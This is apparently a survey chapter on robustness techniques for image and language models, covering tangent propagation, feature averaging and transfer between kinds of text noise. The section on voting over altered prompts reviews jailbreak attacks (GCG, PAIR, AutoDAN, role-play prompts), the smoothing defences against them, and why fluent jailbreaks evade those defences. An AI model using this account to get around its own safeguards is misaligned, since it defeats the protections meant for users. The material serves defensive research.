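Adding up separate tangents also requires the transformation to be smooth, and the transformations in ordinary image software often aren't. To shift an image by a fraction of a pixel, programs commonly use bilinear resampling, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of its neighbours. A pixel brighter than those on either side gets darker whether the image moves left or right, so its brightness, as a function of the shift, has a kink at zero, like |u|, instead of a single slope.

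Bounja and Sakat (2026), in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*, showed that, because of these kinks, measuring rotation and translation separately can miss part of their combined effect, however small the movements. Suppose rotation moves a pixel sideways by u₁, translation moves it by u₂, and the output changes by |u₁ + u₂|. Measured separately, the effects are |u₁| and |u₂|. If u₁ = 1 and u₂ = −1, the movements cancel and the output stays the same, but adding the separate effects predicts a change of 2.

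The kinks in their formula have positive and negative weights. These can cancel for each transformation alone but not for the two combined, so a model could have zero sensitivity to small rotations and to small translations and still react when both are applied at once. Testing a new combination of familiar perturbations can therefore reveal sensitivity that separate tests miss, even when each perturbation is tiny.

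Bounja and Sakat measured how much the missing part matters in trained image classifiers. On 96 small photographs, they predicted the change in a classifier's margin, its preference for one class over a rival. The typical error was 0.195 when they added separate effects and 0.117 when they used a joint formula. On a second set of photographs, they predicted whether each of 16,384 transformed images would get a different label from the original. The joint formula modestly reduced the error rate, from 11.97% to 10.23%. Probing the network with a very small version of each combined transformation did slightly better, at 10.00%. They also used both methods to choose transformations that would fool a classifier. Those chosen with the joint formula changed the label of 51 out of 512 images, compared with 41 for those chosen by adding separate effects.

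None of these classifiers was trained with tangent propagation, so the experiments don't show how often the method fails for this reason. The problem also depends on how the software processes images. The first-order kink largely disappeared with bicubic resampling, which is smoother, and Simard and colleagues blurred their digits slightly before computing tangents.

### What a tangent could mean for text

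A typo can't be made gradually smaller, as a derivative requires, because there is no text halfway between "pleasant" and "pleasamt". But language models turn text into vectors of numbers, called embeddings, and compute further vectors, called hidden states, in each layer. One can subtract the vector for a clean sentence from the vector for its perturbed version and use the difference in place of a tangent.

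*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses this idea to analyse two prompts with the same meaning. If their hidden states are h₀ and h₁, then

change in a token's log-probability ≈ gradient at h₀ · (h₁ − h₀)

A token is a word or piece of a word, and its log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. A counterpart of tangent propagation would train this product towards zero. The approximation leaves out terms that grow with the square of the distance between h₀ and h₁, and a developer can't freely shrink that distance because the nearest alternative wording may be far away. As in the cos(4θ) example, a zero slope can be misleading over a long step. Text also has no equivalent of the six image directions, so the difference vector for a new kind of typo isn't guaranteed in general to be a combination of the trained ones.

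An older approach learns the directions from data. In *The Manifold Tangent Classifier*, Rifai, Dauphin and colleagues first trained a network to compress and reconstruct its inputs, with a penalty on sensitivity to input changes. The penalty reduces sensitivity in every direction, but to reconstruct inputs accurately, the network must stay sensitive to the directions that separate neighbouring examples. The researchers then extracted the directions to which the network remained most sensitive and used them as tangent vectors, penalizing a classifier's sensitivity along them. This assumes that most variation in those directions leaves the class unchanged. On handwritten digits, adding the tangent penalty cut the error rate from 1.04% to 0.81%.

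They also applied the first stage to Reuters news stories, representing each story by which of the 2,000 most frequent words it used. The learned directions corresponded to adding or removing similar words and removing irrelevant ones. These changes are a plausible text counterpart of a small rotation, but they reported no classification results for the stories. With this method, the developer doesn't have to list perturbations in advance, but it can only find variation that the training data contains, and edited news stories contain few typos and no jailbreaks.

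Work from 2026 looks for similar directions in modern embeddings. *LAG-XAI* (2026) models paraphrasing as a matrix multiplication plus a shift, and steers the matrix towards the main directions in which real paraphrases differ. It describes these as practical approximations to the directions that generate small transformations. *Controlled Paraphrase Geometry in Sentence Embedding Space* (2026) builds families of similar sentences by filling slots in templates. A family's embeddings occupy more dimensions when more slots vary together, so covering freer rewording would take more tangent vectors.

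Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, tested whether such directions affect what a model outputs. They wrote 1,400 groups of sentences, each containing an original, 20 paraphrases and 20 sentences with a different meaning. One original was "What is the official language of France?", with a paraphrase about which language "holds official status" and a changed version about the national currency. They searched nine language models for directions along which the hidden states varied a lot with meaning and little with paraphrasing.

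They then replaced the part of a hidden state lying along these directions with the same part from another sentence. They measured the effect on the model's next-token probabilities by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.03 to 0.05 when the replacement came from a paraphrase, 0.34 to 0.43 when it came from a sentence with a different meaning in the same group, and about 0.98 when it came from another group.

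The separation was incomplete. Replacing the remaining part, which should contain only wording, also changed the output noticeably, even when the donor was a paraphrase. A penalty on those directions might therefore suppress some meaning as well as wording. Dasgupta and colleagues also fitted separate directions for each group of sentences and don't claim that one set works for all. They tested on held-out paraphrases of the same general kind and did not train any model to be more robust.

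A brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that trained a language model with tangent propagation and tested it on a held-out type of text perturbation. The most similar method in current use is probably activation consistency training, which penalises the whole difference between a model's internal activations on clean and wrapped prompts, so the change doesn't have to be small.

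## Feature averaging and voting over altered prompts

In feature averaging, the developer runs the model on every transformed copy of an input and averages the results, so the final output is exactly the same for every copy. This guarantee holds even for inputs unlike anything in training, but it covers only the transformations included in the average. Data augmentation and tangent propagation instead try to train the model to be invariant, which does not guarantee invariance on new inputs.

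### Averaging over a whole group

Let G be a finite group of transformations, such as the four quarter turns of an image, and let |G| be the number of them. The averaged function f° is

f°(x) = (1/|G|) × Σ_g f(gx)

where the sum runs over every g in G. To test for invariance, transform the input by any member h of the group and then average:

f°(hx) = (1/|G|) × Σ_g f(ghx)

f°(hx) = (1/|G|) × Σ_g′ f(g′x) = f°(x)

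In the second line, g′ stands for gh. Combining two members of a group gives another member, and because h can be undone, different choices of g give different values of gh. The sum therefore has the same terms as before, in a different order. For an upright photograph, the average covers the outputs at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. If the photograph is first turned by 90 degrees, the average covers the outputs at 90, 180, 270 and 360 degrees, which are the same four because a 360-degree turn is equivalent to 0.

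The proof doesn't depend on the training data or on f, so feature averaging makes even an untrained network exactly invariant, though its answers are still useless. When Lyle and colleagues tested networks trained on digits with images of clothing, they left out feature averaging because its variation across rotations would have been zero by construction.

A developer can also average the features in a hidden layer over all the altered copies of a prompt. The later layers then receive the same input whichever copy the model is given, so the final output is still invariant.

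### Samples and changes with no inverse

The computation needed for exact averaging grows quickly. The letters of "pleasant" have 20,160 distinct orders, and the total for a sentence is the product of the counts for its words. Developers therefore often average over a sample, but then the proof no longer applies. Suppose a model outputs 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5 for the four rotations of an image, and the developer averages only the input and its quarter turn. The result is (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7 for the upright image and (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3 for the image turned by 90 degrees.

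Averaging over a fresh random sample of altered copies for each input gives the right average plus noise. If the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2 across copies, the average of 25 independent draws has a typical error of 0.2/√25, or 0.04. Lyle and colleagues add that the result can also be biased if non-linear layers follow the averaged features.

The proof also fails when the transformations don't form a group. Suppose a typing error turns every "n" into "m", and the classifier's outputs are averaged over each word with and without the error. If the classifier outputs 0.9 for "pleasant" and 0.5 for "pleasamt", the average for "pleasant" is 0.7. But "pleasamt" has no "n" to change, so both of its versions are identical and its average stays at 0.5. Averaging therefore only reduces the gap between the two words from 0.4 to 0.2.

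Swapping the letters "n" and "m" throughout the prompt would solve this. Doing it twice restores the text, so the swap and leaving the text unchanged form a group. But the averaged model could no longer tell "map" from "nap". Role-play frames have the same problem as typos, because adding a second frame to a request puts one frame inside another and never restores the clean prompt.

### What averaging does to errors

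When the loss is convex, the loss at an average is at most the average of the losses (Jensen's inequality), so averaging a model's outputs over an orbit can't raise the average loss. For squared error, exact averaging removes the variance term, which augmentation only discourages. If the correct output is 1 and a model gives 0.9 and 0.5 for two copies of an input, averaging cuts the mean squared error from 0.13 to 0.09.

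Lyle and colleagues use this to prove that a model's averaged version has a training loss no higher than the model's augmented risk. The same holds for expected loss on new data if transformed inputs are as common there as the originals.

Accuracy is not a convex loss, so averaging can lower it. For example, a yes-or-no classifier with a threshold of 0.5 might output 0.51 for nine altered copies of an input and 0 for the tenth, when the correct label is "yes". It classifies 90% of the copies correctly, but the average output is 0.459, so the averaged model gets all ten wrong. Lyle and colleagues construct a similar counterexample. In their experiments with clothing images, averaging at test time consistently lowered the loss without noticeably harming accuracy, but accuracy didn't improve as much as the loss.

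They also compare the methods using PAC-Bayes bounds, which are upper limits on the error on new data that hold with high probability. Such a bound rises with the training error and with a complexity term, which measures how far training moves the distribution over models from one fixed in advance. Averaging never increases the complexity term, because it merges functions that share the same average. Invariance can narrow the choice of functions considerably. For example, only 16 of the 256 ways to label the eight strings of three binary digits as 0 or 1 ignore the order of the digits.

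The upper bound on error for feature averaging is at least as low as the bound for augmentation, and the standard bound for augmentation is no lower than the bound for ordinary training. A smaller upper bound doesn't prove that the error itself is smaller. The bounds also assume that new data come from the same distribution as the training data, so they don't guarantee anything about performance on a new type of perturbation.

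Training with averaging can make a network dependent on it. Lyle and colleagues trained convolutional networks on clothing images rotated by any whole number of degrees, averaging over a few sampled rotations. As training went on, the networks' loss on single copies of an image rose, and they achieved a low loss only with averaging. This happens because the training loss depends only on the average. If the target is 1, outputs of 1.6 and 0.4 average to the correct answer, although each has a squared error of 0.36 that augmentation would penalise.

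A developer who trains with feature averaging and then drops it to save computation could end up with a poor model. Lyle and colleagues recommend averaging at deployment even for models trained with augmentation. Exact averaging during training didn't always help. With four rotations, it lowered a network's training loss but led to more overfitting.

### A translation model that ignores letter order

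Reordering the letters of a word is a text perturbation that does form a group, and it has a cheap exact average. The translation model that Belinkov and Bisk built to ignore scrambling, which they call meanChar, represents a word by the mean of its letters' embeddings. One can derive this mean from a very crude feature, φ, which reads only the first letter of a word. If the letters are c₁ to cₙ and e(c) is the embedding of letter c, then φ(w) = e(c₁). There are n! orders of the letters, and each letter comes first in (n − 1)! of them, so the average over all orders is

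φ°(w) = (1/n!) × Σᵢ (n − 1)! × e(cᵢ) = (1/n) × Σᵢ e(cᵢ)

For "pleasant", adding up eight embeddings replaces an average over 40,320 orders (counting the two a's as different letters).

The table gives BLEU scores for models trained only on clean text. The ordinary model combines letter embeddings with order-sensitive filters.

| Source language | Ordinary model, clean text | meanChar, clean or scrambled | meanChar, keyboard typos | meanChar, natural errors |
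|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 42.54 | 34.26 | 4.27 | 12.58 |
| German | 34.79 | 27.53 | 3.34 | 9.41 |
| Czech | 25.99 | 3.73 | 2.06 | 3.25 |

Because meanChar ignores letter order, it translates fully scrambled French as well as clean French, while the ordinary model can barely translate the scrambled text. But letter order also carries information that a translator needs. On clean French, meanChar scores about 8 points lower than the ordinary model, and it fails on Czech, possibly, as Belinkov and Bisk suggest, because Czech words have more complex forms.

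Exact invariance to scrambling did not protect meanChar against the other two types. The ordinary French model scored higher on both. Some of that gap arises because meanChar translates worse in general, but meanChar also kept a smaller share of its clean score on typos, 12% compared with 19% for the ordinary model.

Replacing a letter, unlike reordering letters, changes the mean of a word's letter embeddings. Typing "pleasamt" for "pleasant" shifts the mean by [e(m) − e(n)]/8, and the same typo in a four-letter word shifts it twice as far.

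Adding augmentation to meanChar gave erratic results. Training on keyboard typos raised the French score on typos to 29.75, but the score reached only 8.84 in German and 1.90 in Czech. Training the French model on a mixture of scrambles, typos and natural errors gave scores of about 3 on all three kinds of error. Because meanChar represents scrambled and clean words identically, the scrambles can't have made the task harder, so the low scores probably reflect a failure of training more than a limit of the representation.

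### Voting on altered copies of a prompt

Defences for chat assistants take a vote, because a refusal and a set of instructions have no sensible average. The approach comes from randomised smoothing, in which an image classifier labels many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common label. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to jailbreaks. The defence makes several copies of the prompt and randomly inserts or replaces a set percentage of the characters in each one. The model answers every copy, and an automated judge decides which answers are harmful. If more than half are, the defence returns one of the harmful answers; otherwise it returns one of the others.

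Robey and colleagues targeted an attack called GCG, in which an optimisation program adds a string of apparent nonsense to a harmful request. The attack succeeded in 98% of attempts against Vicuna and 51% against Llama 2, both open models. But the strings are fragile, and replacing random characters in more than six copies of the prompt, then voting over the responses, brought both rates below 1%.

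Let α be the chance that the defence blocks one altered copy of a given prompt. If it makes N copies independently, the chance that the vote blocks the attack is

P(block) = Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies from N. With five copies and α = 0.8, the chances of exactly three, four and five blocks are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, which add up to 0.94. With α = 0.3 they are 0.132, 0.028 and 0.002, or 0.16 in total.

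| Chance of blocking one copy | Vote of 5 copies | Vote of 11 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Voting strengthens a defence that usually works on a prompt and weakens one that usually fails. More copies make both effects larger.

The value of α has to be specific to each prompt, because an average over many prompts can mislead. Suppose a defence blocks 80% of all altered copies. If every prompt has a 0.8 chance of being blocked each time, voting over five copies raises protection to 94%. But if the defence blocks every copy of four prompts out of five and no copies of the fifth, protection stays at 80% however many copies it makes.

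If the model refuses each altered copy of a harmful prompt only 30% of the time, a developer can raise the overall refusal rate to 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, by refusing whenever at least one of five copies gets a refusal. But this rule increases over-refusal. If the model wrongly refuses each altered copy of a harmless question 10% of the time, a majority vote refuses the question about 1% of the time, and the stricter rule refuses it 41% of the time. SmoothLLM blocks a prompt when exactly half of the answers are harmful, so with two copies a single refusal is enough. This tie rule helps explain how two copies with replaced characters cut the attack's success from 98% to 14% on Vicuna.

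### What the guarantees assume

To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that an attack string is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails exactly when at least k of the string's characters change. They then only need to calculate how often enough of the random edits fall inside the string. Their average Llama 2 prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the attack string. Altering 10% of the prompt changes 16 characters, on average about nine of them in the string, so an attack with k = 5 would usually fail.

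In practice the cut-off isn't so sharp. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that attack success declines gradually as more characters change. One of their fitted curves for Llama 2 is

attack success rate = 0.165 × e^(−0.112k) + 0.043

Changing ten characters lowers the attack's success rate to about 10%, and on this curve no number of changes brings it below 4%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore replace the old assumption with a weaker one, that after k or more changes the attack succeeds with probability at most ε. A developer has to estimate ε from existing attacks, but a jailbreak in a new style would have its own ε, which nobody could have measured in advance. Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested two 7-billion-parameter models and warn that the fitted values may not carry over to other models or attacks.

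A more general theorem drops the assumption about attack strings. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, show that a vote blocks an attack with probability at least 1 − ε if

α ≥ ½ + √[ln(1/ε) / (2N)]

Here ε is the failure rate of the whole vote. For 95% protection, α must be at least 0.89 with ten copies and 0.62 with a hundred. This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary, since the exact formula gives 99.4% protection for ten copies at α = 0.8. In both versions, extra copies help only if α is above one half, and a developer can't use the theorem to determine whether α exceeds one half for a new kind of attack.

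### Fluent jailbreaks

A role-play jailbreak doesn't depend on an exact string. Its story stays readable after a few letters change, so α may be close to the model's ordinary chance of refusing. Semantic smoothing tries to disrupt such prompts by rewriting them. In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) used seven kinds of rewriting, including paraphrase, translation and summary, and again took a majority vote. A summary may leave out the fictional setting and expose the request.

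They also trained a small network to choose a rewriting method for each prompt. Its training data included jailbreaks from GCG and from PAIR, an attack in which a second language model writes readable prompts, but none from AutoDAN, which gradually refines hand-written jailbreaks. With rewriting methods chosen at random, PAIR and AutoDAN each succeeded against Vicuna in 44% of attempts. The trained network reduced the rates to 20% for PAIR and 26% for AutoDAN, so most of the improvement carried over to the unseen attack.

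The transfer may have been fairly easy because both attacks produce readable text and the network had learned to favour summaries and reformatting for suspicious prompts. Summaries alone reduced both rates to 28%. Each rate comes from only 50 requests, and the attacks targeted undefended models without adapting to the defence.

Lin and colleagues combine the two approaches by disrupting characters or words and then rewriting the result. They compared the methods on several models, including Qwen2.5, a small open model. The table's first three columns give attack success rates, and the last gives accuracy on harmless instructions. AutoDAN-Turbo is a later attack that combines several jailbreak strategies. The figures for the two methods that rewrite prompts come from versions with a trained selection network.

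| Defence on Qwen2.5 | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instruction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4% | 32% | 60% | 61.6% |
| SmoothLLM | 12.0% | 24% | 53% | 31.3% |
| Semantic smoothing | 2.4% | 14% | 46% | 56.2% |
| Disrupt and rewrite | 1.0% | 10% | 38% | 58.0% |

SmoothLLM halves the model's accuracy on harmless instructions and provides only modest protection. The rewriting methods do much better on both measures, but AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeds in more than a third of attempts against even the best of them. Voting also multiplies the computation. In a test on GCG, Lin and colleagues' method took 0.7 seconds with one copy and 7.7 seconds with ten.

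They also found that disrupting characters worked better against GCG, while disrupting words worked better against PAIR. They mix the two at random because a defender doesn't know which attack is coming. Voting therefore leaves the developer with much the same choice as augmentation, since the developer must still pick alterations without knowing whether they will suit the attack.

Results on larger and newer models are less favourable. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters on 100 jailbreak prompts written in ordinary language, most of them from public sources. The average attack success rate was 13.33% without a defence, 15.17% with SmoothLLM and 16.00% with semantic smoothing. A third voting method, which hides 30% of the prompt and has the model fill in the gaps, lowered the rate to 10.66%.

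These averages hide large differences between models. Even without a defence, four of the six refused every prompt, so adding one could only leave their rates unchanged or raise them. Nearly all the useful evidence comes from the other two.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Semantic smoothing | Hide and fill in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 32% | 36% |
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 62.5% | 28% |

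Every voting method made Phi-4 less safe, whereas hiding parts of the prompt and filling them in halved the attack success rate on Granite. Most cells have about 100 prompts per model and there are many comparisons, so the smaller differences, including Granite's improvement under SmoothLLM, could be due to chance. The results are stronger evidence that these defences are unreliable than that they are generally harmful.

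Pratap and colleagues attribute the failures to alterations that leave the meaning of the jailbreak intact, so the vote mostly matches what the model would have done without the defence. They found a similar pattern in a defence that deletes the end of a prompt in stages and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. In all 1,800 records, the filter gave every version of a prompt the same verdict, so checking more versions added nothing.

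PAIR may look easier to stop than these public prompts because its attacker tunes each prompt to a particular model. Such a prompt may barely work, so almost any change breaks it. A jailbreak that people have copied between forums and used on many models has already worked under a good deal of variation.

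## Transfer between kinds of noise in text

The guarantees for data augmentation, tangent propagation and feature averaging cover only the transformations a developer chose and some combinations of them. Only experiments can therefore show whether training on one kind of noise helps with another.

### Six French test sets

Belinkov and Bisk trained separate copies of a French-to-English model, which they call charCNN, on clean text and on each of their five noise types. The model's filters cover six letters at a time, so it is sensitive to letter order. Every training set had the same number of sentences and words, and they tested each copy on all six kinds of text. The last two rows of the table show copies trained on mixtures of noise types. The figures are BLEU scores.

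| Trained on | Clean text | Adjacent swap | Scrambled middle | Full scramble | Keyboard typo | Natural error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 42.54 | 10.52 | 9.71 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| Adjacent swap | 39.01 | 42.56 | 33.64 | 2.72 | 4.85 | 16.43 |
| Scrambled middle | 42.46 | 42.19 | 42.17 | 3.36 | 6.20 | 18.22 |
| Full scramble | 39.53 | 39.46 | 39.13 | 39.73 | 3.11 | 16.63 |
| Keyboard typo | 38.49 | 10.56 | 8.69 | 1.08 | 38.88 | 16.86 |
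| Natural error | 28.77 | 12.45 | 8.39 | 1.03 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
| Scramble and typo | 39.23 | 38.85 | 38.89 | 39.13 | 38.22 | 18.71 |
| Scramble, typo and natural | 36.97 | 36.92 | 36.65 | 36.64 | 35.25 | 31.77 |

Training on a noise type removes most of the harm from that type. A model trained on clean text scores 1.71 on fully scrambled words, and training on full scrambles raises this to 39.73. It also raises scores on adjacent swaps and scrambled middles to about 39, but these are only milder cases of a full scramble. The reverse doesn't hold, since the model trained on scrambled middles scores only 3.36 when the first and last letters move too.

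Training on text with swapped adjacent letters raised the score on text with scrambled middle letters from 9.71 to 33.64, although the training text had at most one swap per word. Robustness therefore transferred to a similar but more severe kind of noise. Short words make this transfer easier, because a four-letter word has only two middle letters and shuffling them can at most swap them.

Between scrambles, typos and natural errors there is almost no transfer, and some of it is negative. For training on full scrambles, the transfer gains are:

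full scramble → keyboard typo: 3.11 − 8.26 = −5.15

full scramble → natural error: 16.63 − 17.42 = −0.79

In French, German and Czech, training on any of the three kinds of scrambling made the model worse at handling typos than the copy trained on clean text. Training on typos changed the French scores on the other four kinds of noise by about one point at most.

The filters' weights suggest why training on scrambles made typos more harmful. In the copy trained on full scrambles, the weights were nearly equal across a filter's six positions, so each filter roughly added up the letters regardless of order, much as meanChar does. This left the model more vulnerable to changed letters. In the copy trained on all three noises, the weights varied by an intermediate amount, and Belinkov and Bisk speculate that different filters handle different noises.

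None of the models trained only on artificial noise did much better on natural errors than the model trained on clean text. The best of them, trained on scrambles and typos together, gained 1.29 points in French and 1.57 in German but lost 1.48 in Czech. Belinkov and Bisk read about 40 of the German errors to find out why. About 34% were phonetic, such as "Tud" for "Tut", and 32% left out a letter. None of their four rules for generating artificial noise leaves out letters or imitates pronunciation.

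### Adding insertions and deletions

*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues, 2019) reports a better result with a different set of artificial noises. During training, each word had a 60% chance of staying unchanged and a 10% chance of each of four errors: losing a letter, gaining one, having one replaced at random, or having two neighbouring letters swapped. The program drew fresh noise on every pass through the data. Natural errors appeared only in the test.

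When the test inserted as many natural errors as it could, the training raised the BLEU score from 12.49 to 23.34 in German, from 11.48 to 19.43 in French and from 16.64 to 18.91 in Czech. It recovered about half of the points lost to errors in German, 28% in French and 21% in Czech, while scores on clean text changed by less than a point. The benefit is much smaller at everyday error rates. When errors affected only 2 to 3% of words, the German score rose by 0.22 and the French by 1.15. In Czech, where errors affected 1.6% of words, the score fell by 0.12.

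They also trained German models on a single noise type and on three of the four types. On natural errors, the model trained without noise scored 12.49, and the model trained on all four types scored 23.34.

| Noise type | Score when it is the only noise | Score when it is the only one left out |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.39 | 14.96 |
| Insertion | 15.00 | 18.81 |
| Substitution | 11.99 | 20.23 |
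| Swap | 14.04 | 23.07 |

Deletion matters most by both measures. Training with insertion alone worked as well as training with insertion, substitution and swap together, so substitution and swap added nothing without deletion. The four types seemed to reinforce one another, since adding deletion to the other three gained 8.38 points, while deletion alone gained 4.90. But a model trained with a single noise type also saw far fewer altered words, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the number of types from the effect of the amount of noise.

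Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletions and insertions help because they change the distances between letters, so the filters have to handle letters in unexpected places. They argue that this is why their training worked where Belinkov and Bisk's had failed. In the ablation, swaps and substitutions, the edits most similar to Belinkov and Bisk's, helped little or not at all on their own, which is consistent with this explanation.

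This looks more like better coverage of natural errors than transfer to a new type. Random deletion can turn "selbst" into "sebst", a real German mistake that Belinkov and Bisk list. It can also produce many misspellings based on pronunciation, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem". Real writers make these mistakes in particular places and for particular reasons, while the training program inserts them at random, so the distribution of errors is new even though most of the individual edits aren't.

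A stricter test would separate natural errors that are one random edit away from the correct word from those that are further away, such as "Temer" for "Thema". Karpukhin and colleagues report one score for all natural errors, so it is unclear whether the model improved on the harder ones. The finding is still useful to developers because it means they don't need to collect real mistakes, although designing the synthetic noise required knowing that people leave letters out.

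The gains did not extend to text that differs from standard writing in other ways. On Reddit posts, the same kind of training lowered the English-to-French score from 21.1 to 20.6 and raised the French-to-English score from 23.6 to 24.1. The posts contain relatively few spelling errors but have slang, emoticons, new names and shortenings such as "catho" for "catholique". Karpukhin and colleagues call the result preliminary because they didn't try many noise settings.

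### From spelling to wording

A user can also word a correctly spelled sentence in an unusual way. *Machine Translation Robustness to Natural Asemantic Variation* (Bremerman, Ren and May, 2022) studied rewordings that should leave the English translation unchanged. For example, a Japanese speaker can say "she returned the book to me" with a more or less formal verb, or with a masculine word for "me". M2M-100, a large multilingual model, correctly translated a common Portuguese phrase for "please" but translated a rarer one, "por obséquio", as "For obsession".

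Their data came from the language-learning company Duolingo, which had an average of 300 accepted translations for each English sentence. They fine-tuned M2M-100 on different selections and tested it on all the accepted wordings of new sentences. To make the artificial variants, they randomly changed letters and capitalisation in Hungarian and Portuguese, and in Japanese they used rules that add particles for emphasis and change or drop pronouns.

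| Fine-tuning data | Hungarian | Japanese | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3 | 44.6 | 49.5 |
| Most common wording of each sentence | 52.7 | 55.8 | 51.2 |
| Most common wording and nine artificial variants | 51.3 | 55.5 | 52.8 |
| Ten human wordings of each sentence | 65.9 | 65.2 | 67.3 |

Bremerman and colleagues conclude that artificial variants help, though far less than human ones. This holds against the original model, but the second row is a better baseline for measuring transfer because it includes the benefit of training on sentences of the same kind. Against that baseline, the artificial variants changed the BLEU score by −1.4, −0.3 and +1.6. The noise itself therefore contributed very little, even in Japanese, where the rules imitated the variation in the test.

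The human wordings helped with languages that the fine-tuning left out. Fine-tuning on ten human wordings rather than the most common wording raised the Korean score from 59.4 to 64.0 and the Vietnamese score from 64.5 to 68.1. These tests used the same kind of perturbation as the fine-tuning. The more robust models did somewhat worse overall in other settings, including text from other domains and other kinds of noise.

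### When training on one edit hurts another

The negative transfer from scrambles to typos has a parallel in Joshi and He's work on edits that change the correct answer. Their example describes a woman standing next to two children who are eating pizza. The statement "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from this description. Changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three" makes the statement false.

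If every edited pair in training differs only in the verb, a model can fit the pairs by relying on verbs alone. Joshi and He prove a version of this for a linear model. Its inputs include real signals, which always predict the label, and spurious ones, which predict it only in the training data. Editing only some of the real signals makes the rest look spurious. They give the real and spurious signals equal total strength, with the squared strength of the real signals adding up to 1. Augmentation then gives a higher error than no augmentation whenever the edited signals' share is below

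(1 + √13) / 6 ≈ 0.77

So a developer who edits half of the relevant features in this model would do better not to augment at all.

Their experiments with real sentences gave mixed results. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, they trained a separate model on each of three edit types and tested each model on five other types. Eleven of the 15 results were below the baseline. In the worst case, a model trained on inserted words scored 55.0% on added or removed negations, compared with 69.3% for the baseline. The most successful training type, replacing whole phrases, beat the baseline on three of the five other types, probably because phrase replacement is broad enough to include some of them.

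On a second task, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, 10 of the 12 results on edit types not used in training were above the baseline. For example, training on replaced words raised accuracy on changed quantities from 61.0% to 70.8%. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples in this task were edits, compared with half in the first task. A large share of ordinary examples may stop a model from relying too narrowly on the edited words, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

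Accuracy also rose with the number of edit types. Joshi and He added one type at a time, starting with insertions, while keeping the training set the same size, and tested on a separate, more varied dataset. Collecting more edited examples did not make up for a lack of variety. Beyond about 2,000 examples, edited examples gave worse results on that dataset than the same number of ordinary ones.

The choice of perturbation types matters as well as their number. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, used the model RoBERTa to judge whether a statement follows from a table of facts. They then trained it further on 500 statements altered in one of five ways: letter changes, negations, changed numbers, changed places or paraphrases.

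Training on changed numbers raised accuracy on changed places from 70.2% to 83.0%, and training on changed places raised accuracy on changed numbers from 67.2% to 84.6%. Both edits replace one fact with another, so they require much the same skill. But training on changed numbers lowered accuracy on letter changes from 57.3% to 47.3% and on paraphrases from 67.1% to 57.6%. Training on negations, numbers and places together did no better on these two held-out types, with 47.8% on letter changes and 53.9% on paraphrases. Training only on edits that change a fact seems to prepare the model poorly for edits it should ignore.

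Training on all five types together raised average accuracy on those types by 8.5 points. Gupta and colleagues then tested a sixth type, which swaps words within a statement, as in "was inside born of the U.S." The model scored 79% on this test before any training on altered statements and between 71.6% and 74.6% afterwards. These results show no gain over the original model, although Gupta and colleagues describe them as an improvement because accuracy was higher with the largest training set than with the smallest. The test had only about 100 statements, which gives a standard error of roughly four points, so the drop could be due to chance.

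### Robustness from pretraining

Large language models already get some robustness from pretraining, so an experiment that measures what augmentation adds needs to compare the augmented model with both the original model and one fine-tuned on clean data. Joshi and He's comparison of two older models shows how much pretraining can matter. On their varied dataset, BERT scored 59.7% after training on ordinary examples and 60.2% after training on edited ones. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, scored 73.8% and 70.0%. Better pretraining raised the score by about 14 points when the models were trained on ordinary examples, while training on edited examples barely changed BERT's score and lowered RoBERTa's.

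The choice of baseline also changes the interpretation of an experiment with GPT-3.5, a larger model. Gupta and colleagues described one perturbation type in the prompt and gave six worked examples, three of them perturbed. This appeared to transfer widely when compared with a prompt without examples, but most of the apparent transfer came from having examples in the prompt. A prompt about letter changes raised accuracy on negations from 53.0% without examples to 65.3%, while six unperturbed examples raised it to 69.6%. Prompts about one type gave lower accuracy than the unperturbed examples on 15 of the 20 combinations with a different test type.

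A more recent study has the right controls but tests only the kinds of noise used in training. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) fine-tuned two sizes each of the open models Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 on about 123,000 instructions with suitable responses. They altered some of the instructions in six ways: deleting common function words, deleting other words at random, shuffling words, replacing words, inserting words, and adding misspellings. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The last three columns give scores when every test instruction was altered.

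| Model | No tuning, clean test | No tuning | Tuned on clean instructions | Tuned on altered instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 74.3 | 68.6 | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 65.8 | 60.8 | 60.7 | 61.2 |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 85.7 | 80.3 | 80.5 | 80.6 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 75.8 | 68.5 | 71.4 | 72.8 |

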